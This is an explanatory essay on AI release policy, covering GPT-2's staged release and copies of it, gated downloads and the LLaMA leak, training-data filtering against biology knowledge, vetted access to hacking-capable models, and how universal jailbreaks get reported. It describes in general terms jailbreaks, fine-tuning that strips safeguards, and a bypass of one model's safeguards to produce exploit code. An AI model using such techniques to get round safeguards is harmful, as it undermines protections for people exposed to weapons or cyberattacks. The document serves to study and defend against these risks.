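GPT-2's output was hard to detect reliably. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but it had estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At lower accuracy, most flagged posts can be false alarms. If a website checked a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was wrong about 5% of each kind would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people. False alarms would make up 84% of the flagged posts, compared with 9% if the detector were 99.9% accurate. OpenAI published its detector to help other researchers, accepting that people could also use it to practise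 evading detection.

When it released the full model in November, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged it could not know about every threat. The finding is also weak evidence about the full-size model, because until then OpenAI had published only the three smaller ones.

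### A student who changed his mind

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on copying GPT-2, mostly in April and May 2019. The computing power would have been expensive, but a Google programme for researchers lent it to him for free, without asking for formal qualifications. Google was in much the same position as a company that makes DNA to order, because it supplied something essential to the project and could have asked what it was for.

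On 6 June Leahy announced that he planned to publish the full-size copy on 1 July, and promised to stop if anybody gave him a convincing reason. He had already put online his code, a model slightly larger than OpenAI's May release, and instructions for rebuilding the dataset. He defended his plan in about 11,000 words, arguing among other things that the technology might make people better at dealing with misinformation online.

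A week later he decided against it. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong named after his second post, quotes his reasons at length. Many people had written to him, and perhaps a majority supported publication. Three OpenAI researchers talked with him for an hour, and he was reassured that the company had debated the decision far more than its announcement suggested, but he still wasn't convinced.

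Leahy changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He came to think that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2 itself. He wrote that somebody would eventually create something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. Careers and market share can depend on publishing first, so people who delay a release for safety need to know that their colleagues won't ridicule or punish them for it. He wanted researchers to respect such concerns "even if they ultimately turn out to be wrong". He still stood by most of his arguments for publishing, so his decision was very close to the advice of Bostrom and colleagues to comply in action and defy in thought.

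By then Leahy also knew that his copy was poor. In *Addendum*, he compared it with GPT-2 on standard tests of how well a model predicts text. On one test, where lower is better, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his copy scored 109, which means its predictions were roughly as uncertain as a choice among 109 equally likely words. He doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest release. But he believed he had found its faults and that they were easy to fix, so somebody could have used it as a shortcut to a better model. Publishing it would also have undermined his message.

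One commenter on LessWrong called the decision "purely symbolic" and suspected that embarrassment and attention from high-status people had influenced it. The person who started the discussion replied that the friendly hour with OpenAI hadn't changed Leahy's mind, which counts against that explanation. People also debated whether Leahy should have emailed OpenAI privately before setting a public deadline. That would have been more courteous, but Shlegeris confirmed that he wouldn't have talked to Leahy if the plan had stayed private.

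Leahy could consult everybody because announcing the plan did not give anyone the model, whereas asking publicly about a jailbreak can reveal the jailbreak. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which argued in *Why Release a Large Language Model* that delaying release does not solve the problem.

### OpenGPT-2

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a full-size copy of GPT-2 that matched the original on most of the datasets they tested. *OpenGPT-2* argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that many other people could copy it, since the team had done so with no previous experience of language modelling. It also cited research on Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which suggested that such models were the best available tools for recognising machine-written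 text. If so, withholding GPT-2 from the public also withheld it from people trying to detect such text.

They were right that others could copy it. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups who had done so. But none of those groups had published a full-size version by then. Some developers had deliberately followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release the large GPT-2, and Grover's developers at first kept back their largest versions. Shevlane and Dafoe also warned that every researcher can make arguments like "others could do this". Still, so many groups were unlikely to hold back for long. If six of them each had an independent one-in-five chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would publish is about 74% (1 − 0.8^6).

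Training the copy would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but the Google programme that had helped Leahy supplied the computing power here too. Gokaslan and Cohen saved a lot of work by adapting Grover's code. They tried several times to contact GPT-2's authors with questions about the model and its evaluation, but couldn't reach them. OpenAI said it was unclear whom to approach in other organisations about unreleased models. Open-source software projects had solved this problem decades earlier by setting up security addresses that anyone could write to.

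The dataset they built has stayed in use longer than the model. OpenAI had not released its own dataset, so Gokaslan and Cohen collected web pages that Reddit users had recommended and published the result. *AI's Robin Hood* (Brook, 2025) reports that it has since been downloaded more than four million times.

### What the delay was worth

OpenAI's strategy kept a full-size GPT-2 from the public for about six months, until OpenGPT-2 appeared. OpenAI withheld its own full-size model for more than two months after that. By November other developers had also released larger models, so this last stage protected very little. OpenAI said it was keeping to the schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

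Copying also kept getting cheaper. The price fell from $50,000 in August 2019 to $20 in June 2024, a factor of 2,500, halving about every five months. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Gokaslan and Cohen said that slower methods would have cost much less than theirs. But any delay that depends only on the price of computing will end fairly quickly.

OpenAI and its partners used the nine months to measure how convincing GPT-2's text was, test misuse and build a detector. They also gave other developers a practice to imitate. However, nobody produced a reliable defence. GPT-2 had no equivalent of a software patch, and OpenAI recommended combining detectors with human judgement, public education and information about where a text came from. These measures take much longer than nine months to put in place.

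From the start, many academics thought the delay was unnecessary. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction from language researchers, who said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, left open whether the decision was correct but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

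OpenAI had written in its charter nearly a year earlier that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing. This makes it less likely that the company invented the policy for this launch, though it may still have welcomed the publicity. The EFF's complaint was harder to answer in February because the partners' evidence on credibility and extremist propaganda came later.

Two essays in The Gradient, an online AI magazine, disagreed about whether OpenAI should release the full GPT-2 model. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* accepted that people might misuse GPT-2 but argued that restricting access suits only certain kinds of dangerous technology. It concluded that withholding this model was unnecessary for safety and bad for progress. The reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the common assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself.

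The damage to research is easier to show. Gokaslan and Cohen could not tell whether they had filtered their data as OpenAI had. Leahy had to guess at training settings, and his copy failed even though he used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. The missing details slowed down scientists who wanted to check the results as well as people who wanted to copy the model. OpenAI partly remedied this by publishing part of the training data and about 250,000 samples of output from each model, and by letting its partners study the full model.

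OpenAI chose those partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Without such a board, outside auditors might appear to risk losing their access if they shared embarrassing outputs. A board would also bring in a wider range of testers and uses.

Critics could cite the lack of recorded misuse as evidence that they were right. OpenAI answered that misuse would become more likely as models wrote more reliably and coherently. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision five years afterwards. In the passage that Willison quotes, he compared it to being an investor who is right about what will happen but wrong about when.

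### Staged release in 2026

Staged release has become riskier for developers who intend to publish a model's weights eventually. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service on its own machines, planning to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days afterwards, and notes that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

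Companies that never publish their weights can widen access in stages instead, as Anthropic still does. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software, although maintainers have fallen far behind with the fixes. In June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

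It is hard to say how many other developers stage their releases for safety, because outsiders often can't tell why a developer has kept a model back. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that leading companies sometimes keep back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

The time a company gains this way depends on how soon a comparable open-weight model appears. Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models on each day from January to late May 2026. It measured the lag from the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the older closed model's.

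Other estimates differ mainly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on benchmarks with public questions to results on benchmarks with secret ones. Open models do worse on the secret ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, both provide figures for hacking skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the AISI figures.

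| Source | What it measures | Lag in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | general capability | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | hacking skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | hacking skills | 6–7 months |

These lags are not far from the six months between GPT-2's announcement and OpenGPT-2, though most open models of 2026 are rivals that reach a similar level rather than attempts to copy a particular model. The lags may understate the real gap, since outsiders may not have tested a company's best model. AISI describes the lag in hacking skills as preparation time for defenders, and estimates that it was once between six and ten months and has since shrunk.

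An open-weight model can be dangerous well before it catches up with the best closed models. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with the best score on its hacking index, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

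## Gates, licences and filtered training data for open models

A developer who publishes a model such as GLM-5.3 cannot take it back, so any safeguards must be in place before the first download. The developer can control who gets the files, attach conditions to their use, or leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Companies that keep their weights private can also verify customers' identities and relax a model's safeguards for people they trust, as Anthropic and OpenAI began to do on a large scale in 2026.

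### From closed to open

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face described six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. A fully closed model is available only inside the organisation that made it, and outsiders may not know it exists. In a gradual release, as with GPT-2, the developer widens access over time. A hosted model runs on the developer's machines, and people use it through a website or app. An API lets customers connect their own software to the model and sometimes fine-tune it. A downloadable model comes with its weights, and a fully open one also comes with its training data, code and documentation.

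Gradual release fits awkwardly on this scale because it is a timetable that can end at any of the other levels. For safety, the most important boundary is between API access and downloadable weights, because the developer can monitor, limit and cut off people's use of a model through an API, but not once they have downloaded the weights.

Developers can also gate a website, an API or a download by requiring users to get approval first. Solaiman calls gates on downloads unreliable, because researchers share things with others in their circle and the developer can't see who passes on the weights. Solaiman still considers these gates useful because they make sharing harder.

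### What a gate on Hugging Face checks

Any developer who puts a model or dataset on Hugging Face can gate it. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, an applicant logs in, reads the developer's terms and clicks a button to share a username and email address. The developer can add checkboxes and questions about the applicant's employer, country or planned use. By default, the site then grants access immediately, but the developer can switch on manual approval to decide each case. An organisation can also let one request cover a whole collection of models and datasets, including later additions, according to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*.

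The process does not require anyone to verify the applicant's answers. Hugging Face passes them to the developer, who may or may not check them. The only detail Hugging Face determines itself is the applicant's location, and only if the developer wants to exclude users in the European Union because of the model's licence. It uses the applicant's IP address, which identifies an internet connection rather than a person.

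The developer can withdraw approval at any time, but this only blocks further downloads. Existing copies keep working, and the developer cannot know where they go.

The default gate therefore records a promise. That has some value, because most people who make a promise probably mean to keep it, and the developer gets a list of email addresses for warning people about a fault. But anyone can get through with a throwaway address. To verify identity, somebody has to examine evidence that is harder to fake, such as a passport or a company's registration number.

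Manual approval doesn't necessarily involve any such evidence. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a forum user complains about a long wait for several of Meta's Llama models, and a reply suggests using an ungated copy uploaded by another group. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, Meta had turned down an applicant on Hugging Face who could get the same model from Meta's own website. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, liangzi001, an independent developer in China, asked Meta to review a refusal that came without a reason. These individual complaints don't show how often gates go wrong, but they do suggest that a gate can hold up honest applicants while ungated copies are easy to find.

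### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers and reviewed each application manually. The following month, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. CyberScoop reported that someone asked Meta to add the link to its own code page.

A gate on downloads fails if even one approved person passes on the weights. The formula from the unilateralist's curse, 1 − (1 − p)^N, also gives the chance of this happening, where N is the number of people approved and p is each person's chance of leaking the weights. If a developer approves 1,000 people and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. With 5,000 people, it is over 99%.

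Careful selection lowers p, and the linux-distros list shows that a vetted group can often keep a secret. But its members have to stay quiet for two weeks at most, whereas a model's weights would have to stay secret for as long as the model is dangerous, and LLaMA's leaked within weeks.

### Licences that restrict use

A gate often comes with a licence. Traditional open-source licences let people use a work for any purpose, while a use-restricting licence lists purposes that the developer forbids. BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built in the open, came with a use-restricting licence in 2022. Anyone who passes on an altered version must pass on the restrictions too. Hugging Face's instructions give simpler examples of restrictions, such as a promise not to run experiments that harm people.

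To enforce these terms, the developer has to discover a violation, which is difficult when people run the model on their own computers. It then has to identify the violator and take them to court. There is little evidence that developers have done this over a dangerous use.

There is better evidence that some people comply voluntarily. Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to make Alpaca, a version that follows instructions, and withheld its weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article about the leak, pointed out that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. It concluded that openness does more good overall. A licence is probably most useful against a company with a reputation and money to lose, and it does very little to stop an anonymous attacker.

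### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can usually remove that training. If a model never learned the dangerous material, there is much less to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project involving EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. They trained several language models from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, more than four times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

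Their filter had two stages. A simple program searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training data. A small AI classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then selected which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

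The team also tried filtering with the word search alone, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a shorter final phase with more scientific text, the word search alone removed 9.4%. Adding the classifier cut that to 5.0%, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with a public test of "proxy" knowledge, which is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test is multiple-choice with four options, and they found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, filtering helped, but less than circuit breaking,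 a technique applied after training that scrambles a model's processing of chosen subjects.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense, so the team found no sign that the filter had damaged unrelated abilities.

The filtered models also resisted tampering for much longer, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the subjects they had missed. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, one such safeguard, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the missing biology.

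That is still only about 0.06% of the amount of text the models were trained on. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, but they expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The test's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but, as a precaution, not their dataset of filtered text.

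Filtering fails when someone puts the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They point out that a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model to find it. But a novice might still need help understanding it, and a more capable model would help more.

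It is also uncertain how far the results extend to larger models. The models tested were weaker than other open models of their size and were not trained as chatbots. A much stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

Filtering does not suit every kind of danger either. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. If so, hacking skill would be hard to filter out, because a model can learn much of it from ordinary programming.

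### Viral genomes and tiered data

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. According to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), this omission made Evo 2 perform poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans.

Some of the same authors then fine-tuned Evo 2 on genomes of human viruses. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. Better predictions are still far from a working design for a dangerous virus, but leaving data out of training evidently protects less once somebody adds it back. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes the same point about any data that remains on the web.

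Several groups proposed controls on access in early 2026. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) suggests tiers for the tools themselves, with checks on whether a user is legitimate. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026) proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and leaving almost everything else open. Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five levels by how much a model might learn from it.

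| Level | Examples of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly all biological data | open to anyone |
| 1 | genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | managed access, with activity logs |
| 2 | how viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species | users with accredited identities |
| 3 | how viruses that infect humans spread, cause illness and resist treatment | users with an approved purpose |
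| 4 | changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | users who pass advance screening |

At levels 3 and 4, the data would stay in a "trusted research environment". Researchers would send in their programs and get back only results that pass a check. Scientists in England already study health records this way. Researchers would never hold a copy of the data, so it couldn't spread as LLaMA's weights did.

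An open project could not publish a model trained on the most hazardous data, because researchers could not take the weights out either. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the controls would make it safer to publish other models, since an attacker would struggle to find the data needed to fine-tune them. *Deep Ignorance* likewise found that data may be the main obstacle. But the controls would cover only newly created data, so they would do little about viral genomes that are already public.

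Bloomfield and colleagues also base the levels on the largely untested assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially useful for giving a model dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If sequences turn out to be enough, the levels will need revision.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises the idea but asks how it would have worked in the first days of the outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But somebody would have to recognise the outbreak first, and early data can help them do so. Bloomfield and colleagues also want guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, because committees that control access to human genetic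 data in the United States can take months.

Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the proposals, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it". Somebody still has to decide who is legitimate, and community biologists without an institution could find it hard to prove that they are.

### Vetted access to security and biology models

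Anthropic and OpenAI already make such decisions about their own models. In April 2026 Anthropic began a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, with 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that by June, after two months of lobbying by organisations seeking access, the company had opened the project to more than 200 companies and governments. In October Anthropic moved the project's members into the top level of a wider three-level programme.

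OpenAI has two tiers for security, which it calls Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and two for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for biology.

| Access tier | Who can apply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team | organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized | organisations, for up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | organisations, governments and individual adults |
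| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | businesses and other enterprises |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Discovery and Research | organisations, and laboratories at US universities |

Approved users get fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example from the version of the programme that ran in May. GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards declined to write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw. It wrote one for a vetted user, but only the most permissive model would run the exploit against a live target.

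These gates require much more verification than Hugging Face's does. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to have a paid plan, describe their security work and show a government photo ID. They may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. A small testing firm that wants Red Team access must employ at least two certified testers and confirm that it runs background checks. If it lacks a recognised credential, it must also have been in business for at least a year. For the Specialized tier, which covers tests of systems such as power grids, Anthropic reviews applications together with the US government. Anthropic normally keeps records of what members do with the models to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

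Independent researchers, bug hunters and volunteer maintainers can apply only for Anthropic's lowest tier. It covers analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real, but not developing exploits or attack tools. A firm can support its Red Team application with public credit for finding a flaw, but an individual with the same credit can't apply. The linux-distros list is more open to volunteers in this respect because it judges their projects by their public records.

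OpenAI limits individuals more tightly than the table suggests. Individuals can join Daybreak Blue, but this doesn't relax the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model. Those are relaxed only for organisations with Daybreak Red. OpenAI says that a few individuals may have Red as an exception, but that nobody can apply for one.

People who do biology at home have even less chance of getting access. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, reported that only qualified customers in the United States could use GPT-Rosalind at its launch in April. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) records that it became available to organisations worldwide in September, but OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lists no way for an individual to apply. The company also offers its general models with adjusted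 safeguards for biology, but OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits that offer to vetted organisations. A community laboratory might qualify if it is a registered organisation with a business agreement.

Anthropic has tried to help volunteers in other ways. It donated $4 million to open-source security groups when it started Project Glasswing. In August it added $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Volunteers may benefit from this support without using the restricted model, but Anthropic still chooses whom to fund.

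At least one of these gates has failed. On the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a small group from a private chat channel got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. They guessed the model's online address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. TechRadar adds that details from a data breach at another company helped them, and that they said they only wanted to test the model. Anthropic had no evidence that they had reached anything beyond the contractor's systems. Checking the partner organisations could not have prevented this, because the group never applied for access. Nobody has reported that they took the weights, however, and they used the model on machines that Anthropic or its contractor could shut them out of. Anthropic could therefore still stop this leak, unlike the leak of LLaMA.

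## Reporting jailbreaks to AI developers

A company that runs a model on its own machines can repair the model's safeguards, but only after somebody tells it they have failed. The volunteer in the first section had a jailbreak that worked on two companies' models. Suppose the jailbreak is universal, meaning it works consistently across a wide range of harmful requests. Describing it in the chat channel would publish it, so the volunteer has to find someone at each company to tell.

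SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, asks people to email it about problems with its models. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the AI safety non-profit MATS, sent it a universal jailbreak and redacted evidence that a model had explained step by step how to build a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

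### What companies count as a vulnerability

Many AI companies have no public channel for reporting jailbreaks. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no public way to report flaws, 8% offered only a contact address, 16% had a policy but didn't pay for reports, and 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws.

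The 36% figure overstates how hard it is to report a jailbreak, because the sample includes many companies that don't make their own models. Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data-science platforms. But a company with a channel doesn't necessarily accept jailbreaks. Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI-specific flaws, and they differed on which ones they accepted.

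| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in what a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers or their own property. A jailbreak is different because the customer is the attacker and the victims may be people who have never used the product. One reason Google gave for excluding jailbreaks is that they affect only the user's own session. That reasoning makes sense for most software, where people who break their own accounts hurt nobody else, but less so for a model that might explain how to build a weapon. Google also said that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.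 Meta and OpenAI excluded other AI flaws. Meta said that some could not be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI said that some could not be fixed directly.

These policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and companies revise them often. In 2024 alone, at least 20 companies changed what their policies said about AI flaws. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, as of August 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had specific routes for reporting them.

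### One report for many recipients

The volunteer has at least two companies to notify, each with its own form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and groups that keep databases of AI incidents. Three systems accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields.

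Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said this information was critical for deciding which reports to handle first. Researchers who found flaws that affected several developers kept asking Longpre and colleagues where to report them. They often had to fill in several forms, because there was little sign that developers passed reports to their competitors.

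Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool shows which authorities to contact and does not send the report. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can use up to 30.

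Once the reporter names the affected model, FLARE-AI suggests recipients, such as the model's developer, incident databases and coordinators like CERT/CC. The reporter chooses from dozens of organisations, and the tool sends each one the same machine-readable report. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves. By default, FLARE-AI does not ask who the reporter is or keep a copy of the report, so it does not build up a store of unfixed jailbreaks that someone could steal.

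Sending a report widely is also risky, because any recipient can leak the jailbreak, and some incident databases publish what they receive. The volunteer would do better to leave those databases out until the companies have had time to act. FLARE-AI also cannot make a developer answer. Longpre and colleagues have tested the form with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

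### Bounties that require silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found several routes for reporting jailbreaks to the largest developers, which differ in who can use them and what people must sign. Anthropic's general bug bounty policy of May 2026 provides another route. It excludes jailbreaks from rewards but gives an email address for reporting them.

| Developer | Route for a jailbreak | Who can use it | NDA |
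|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons-related | bounty | accepted applicants | yes |
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | reporting programme | anyone | no |
| Anthropic, other | email address | anyone | none mentioned |
| OpenAI, weapons-related | bounty | accepted applicants | yes |
| Google | feedback forms in its products | any user | none mentioned |
| SpaceXAI | email address | anyone | none mentioned |

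The two weapons-related bounties cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of a safety system it hadn't yet released. In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five forbidden biology questions. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI limited this bounty to the model in one product, accepted applications for two months and ended testing on 27 July.

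Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose a jailbreak without the company's express consent, even after the company has fixed the problem. OpenAI's NDA covers every prompt, output, finding and message. These NDAs have no end date, whereas embargoes in open-source security do, and reporters on linux-distros must eventually publish. The NDAs may also stop someone who reports a jailbreak to one company from warning another, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the legal position unclear. The volunteer, whose jailbreak works on two companies' models, would have to settle that question before signing anything.

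The company also decides how serious a report is, often using criteria it doesn't publish. It has a reason to rate problems as minor, because developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. Even he finds that companies dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

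Some secrecy is reasonable, because a participant who publishes early could help attackers, and a model's instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous after the company has fixed the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and the NDA they propose would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs. They object to a ban on saying in general terms that a jailbreak existed and how long the company took to fix it. Such a ban protects the company's reputation much more than it protects the public.

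Strict NDAs may also put off the people a bounty is meant to attract. One forum user with a strong interest in the subject of OpenAI's biology bounty wrote that signing was "a lot to ask". People who refuse to sign can stay silent or post their findings on social media, as many jailbreakers do. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious person who finds a jailbreak might sell it on the black market.

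Mozilla's 0DIN programme offers bounties for jailbreaks of many companies' models. It passes reports to the developers and also sells its customers early access to them. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 61 published reports and 601 hidden ones. For one low-severity jailbreak of three Claude models, 0DIN (2026) gives a disclosure date of 19 August 2025 and a publication date of 11 August 2026, 357 days later. Openwall, by contrast, forbids its members to share embargoed reports with their customers. Early access helps customers test their own systems, but it also means more people could leak an unfixed jailbreak.

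### Whether reporters are legally safe

People who look for jailbreaks have to ask a model for things that its developer forbids, so even honest ones usually break the terms of use. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of the others. But a safe harbour in a security policy may not protect someone who reports a type of flaw that the policy excludes.

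Anthropic asks people to email it jailbreaks in enough detail to reproduce them, but it doesn't state whether the safe harbour in its general bug bounty policy covers those who do. The safe harbour applies to people who, in Anthropic's "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the policy's rules. They must exploit a flaw no further than needed to prove it exists, and must wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else, though they may report similar flaws to other companies. Anthropic promises only not to take legal action, so it could presumably still close a researcher's account.

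A company can't waive criminal law either. In many places, a tester who gets a model to produce child sexual abuse material could commit an offence just by keeping the evidence. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared included any guidance on this.

Companies also have legal worries. A developer that records a jailbreak report creates evidence that it knew about the danger, which could help someone who later sues it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect this is one reason some reports go unanswered. It might explain why SpaceXAI did not respond, but it is also possible that nobody there had time to read the report.

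### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models in June 2026 because of a disagreement over how serious a jailbreak was. On 9 June it had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

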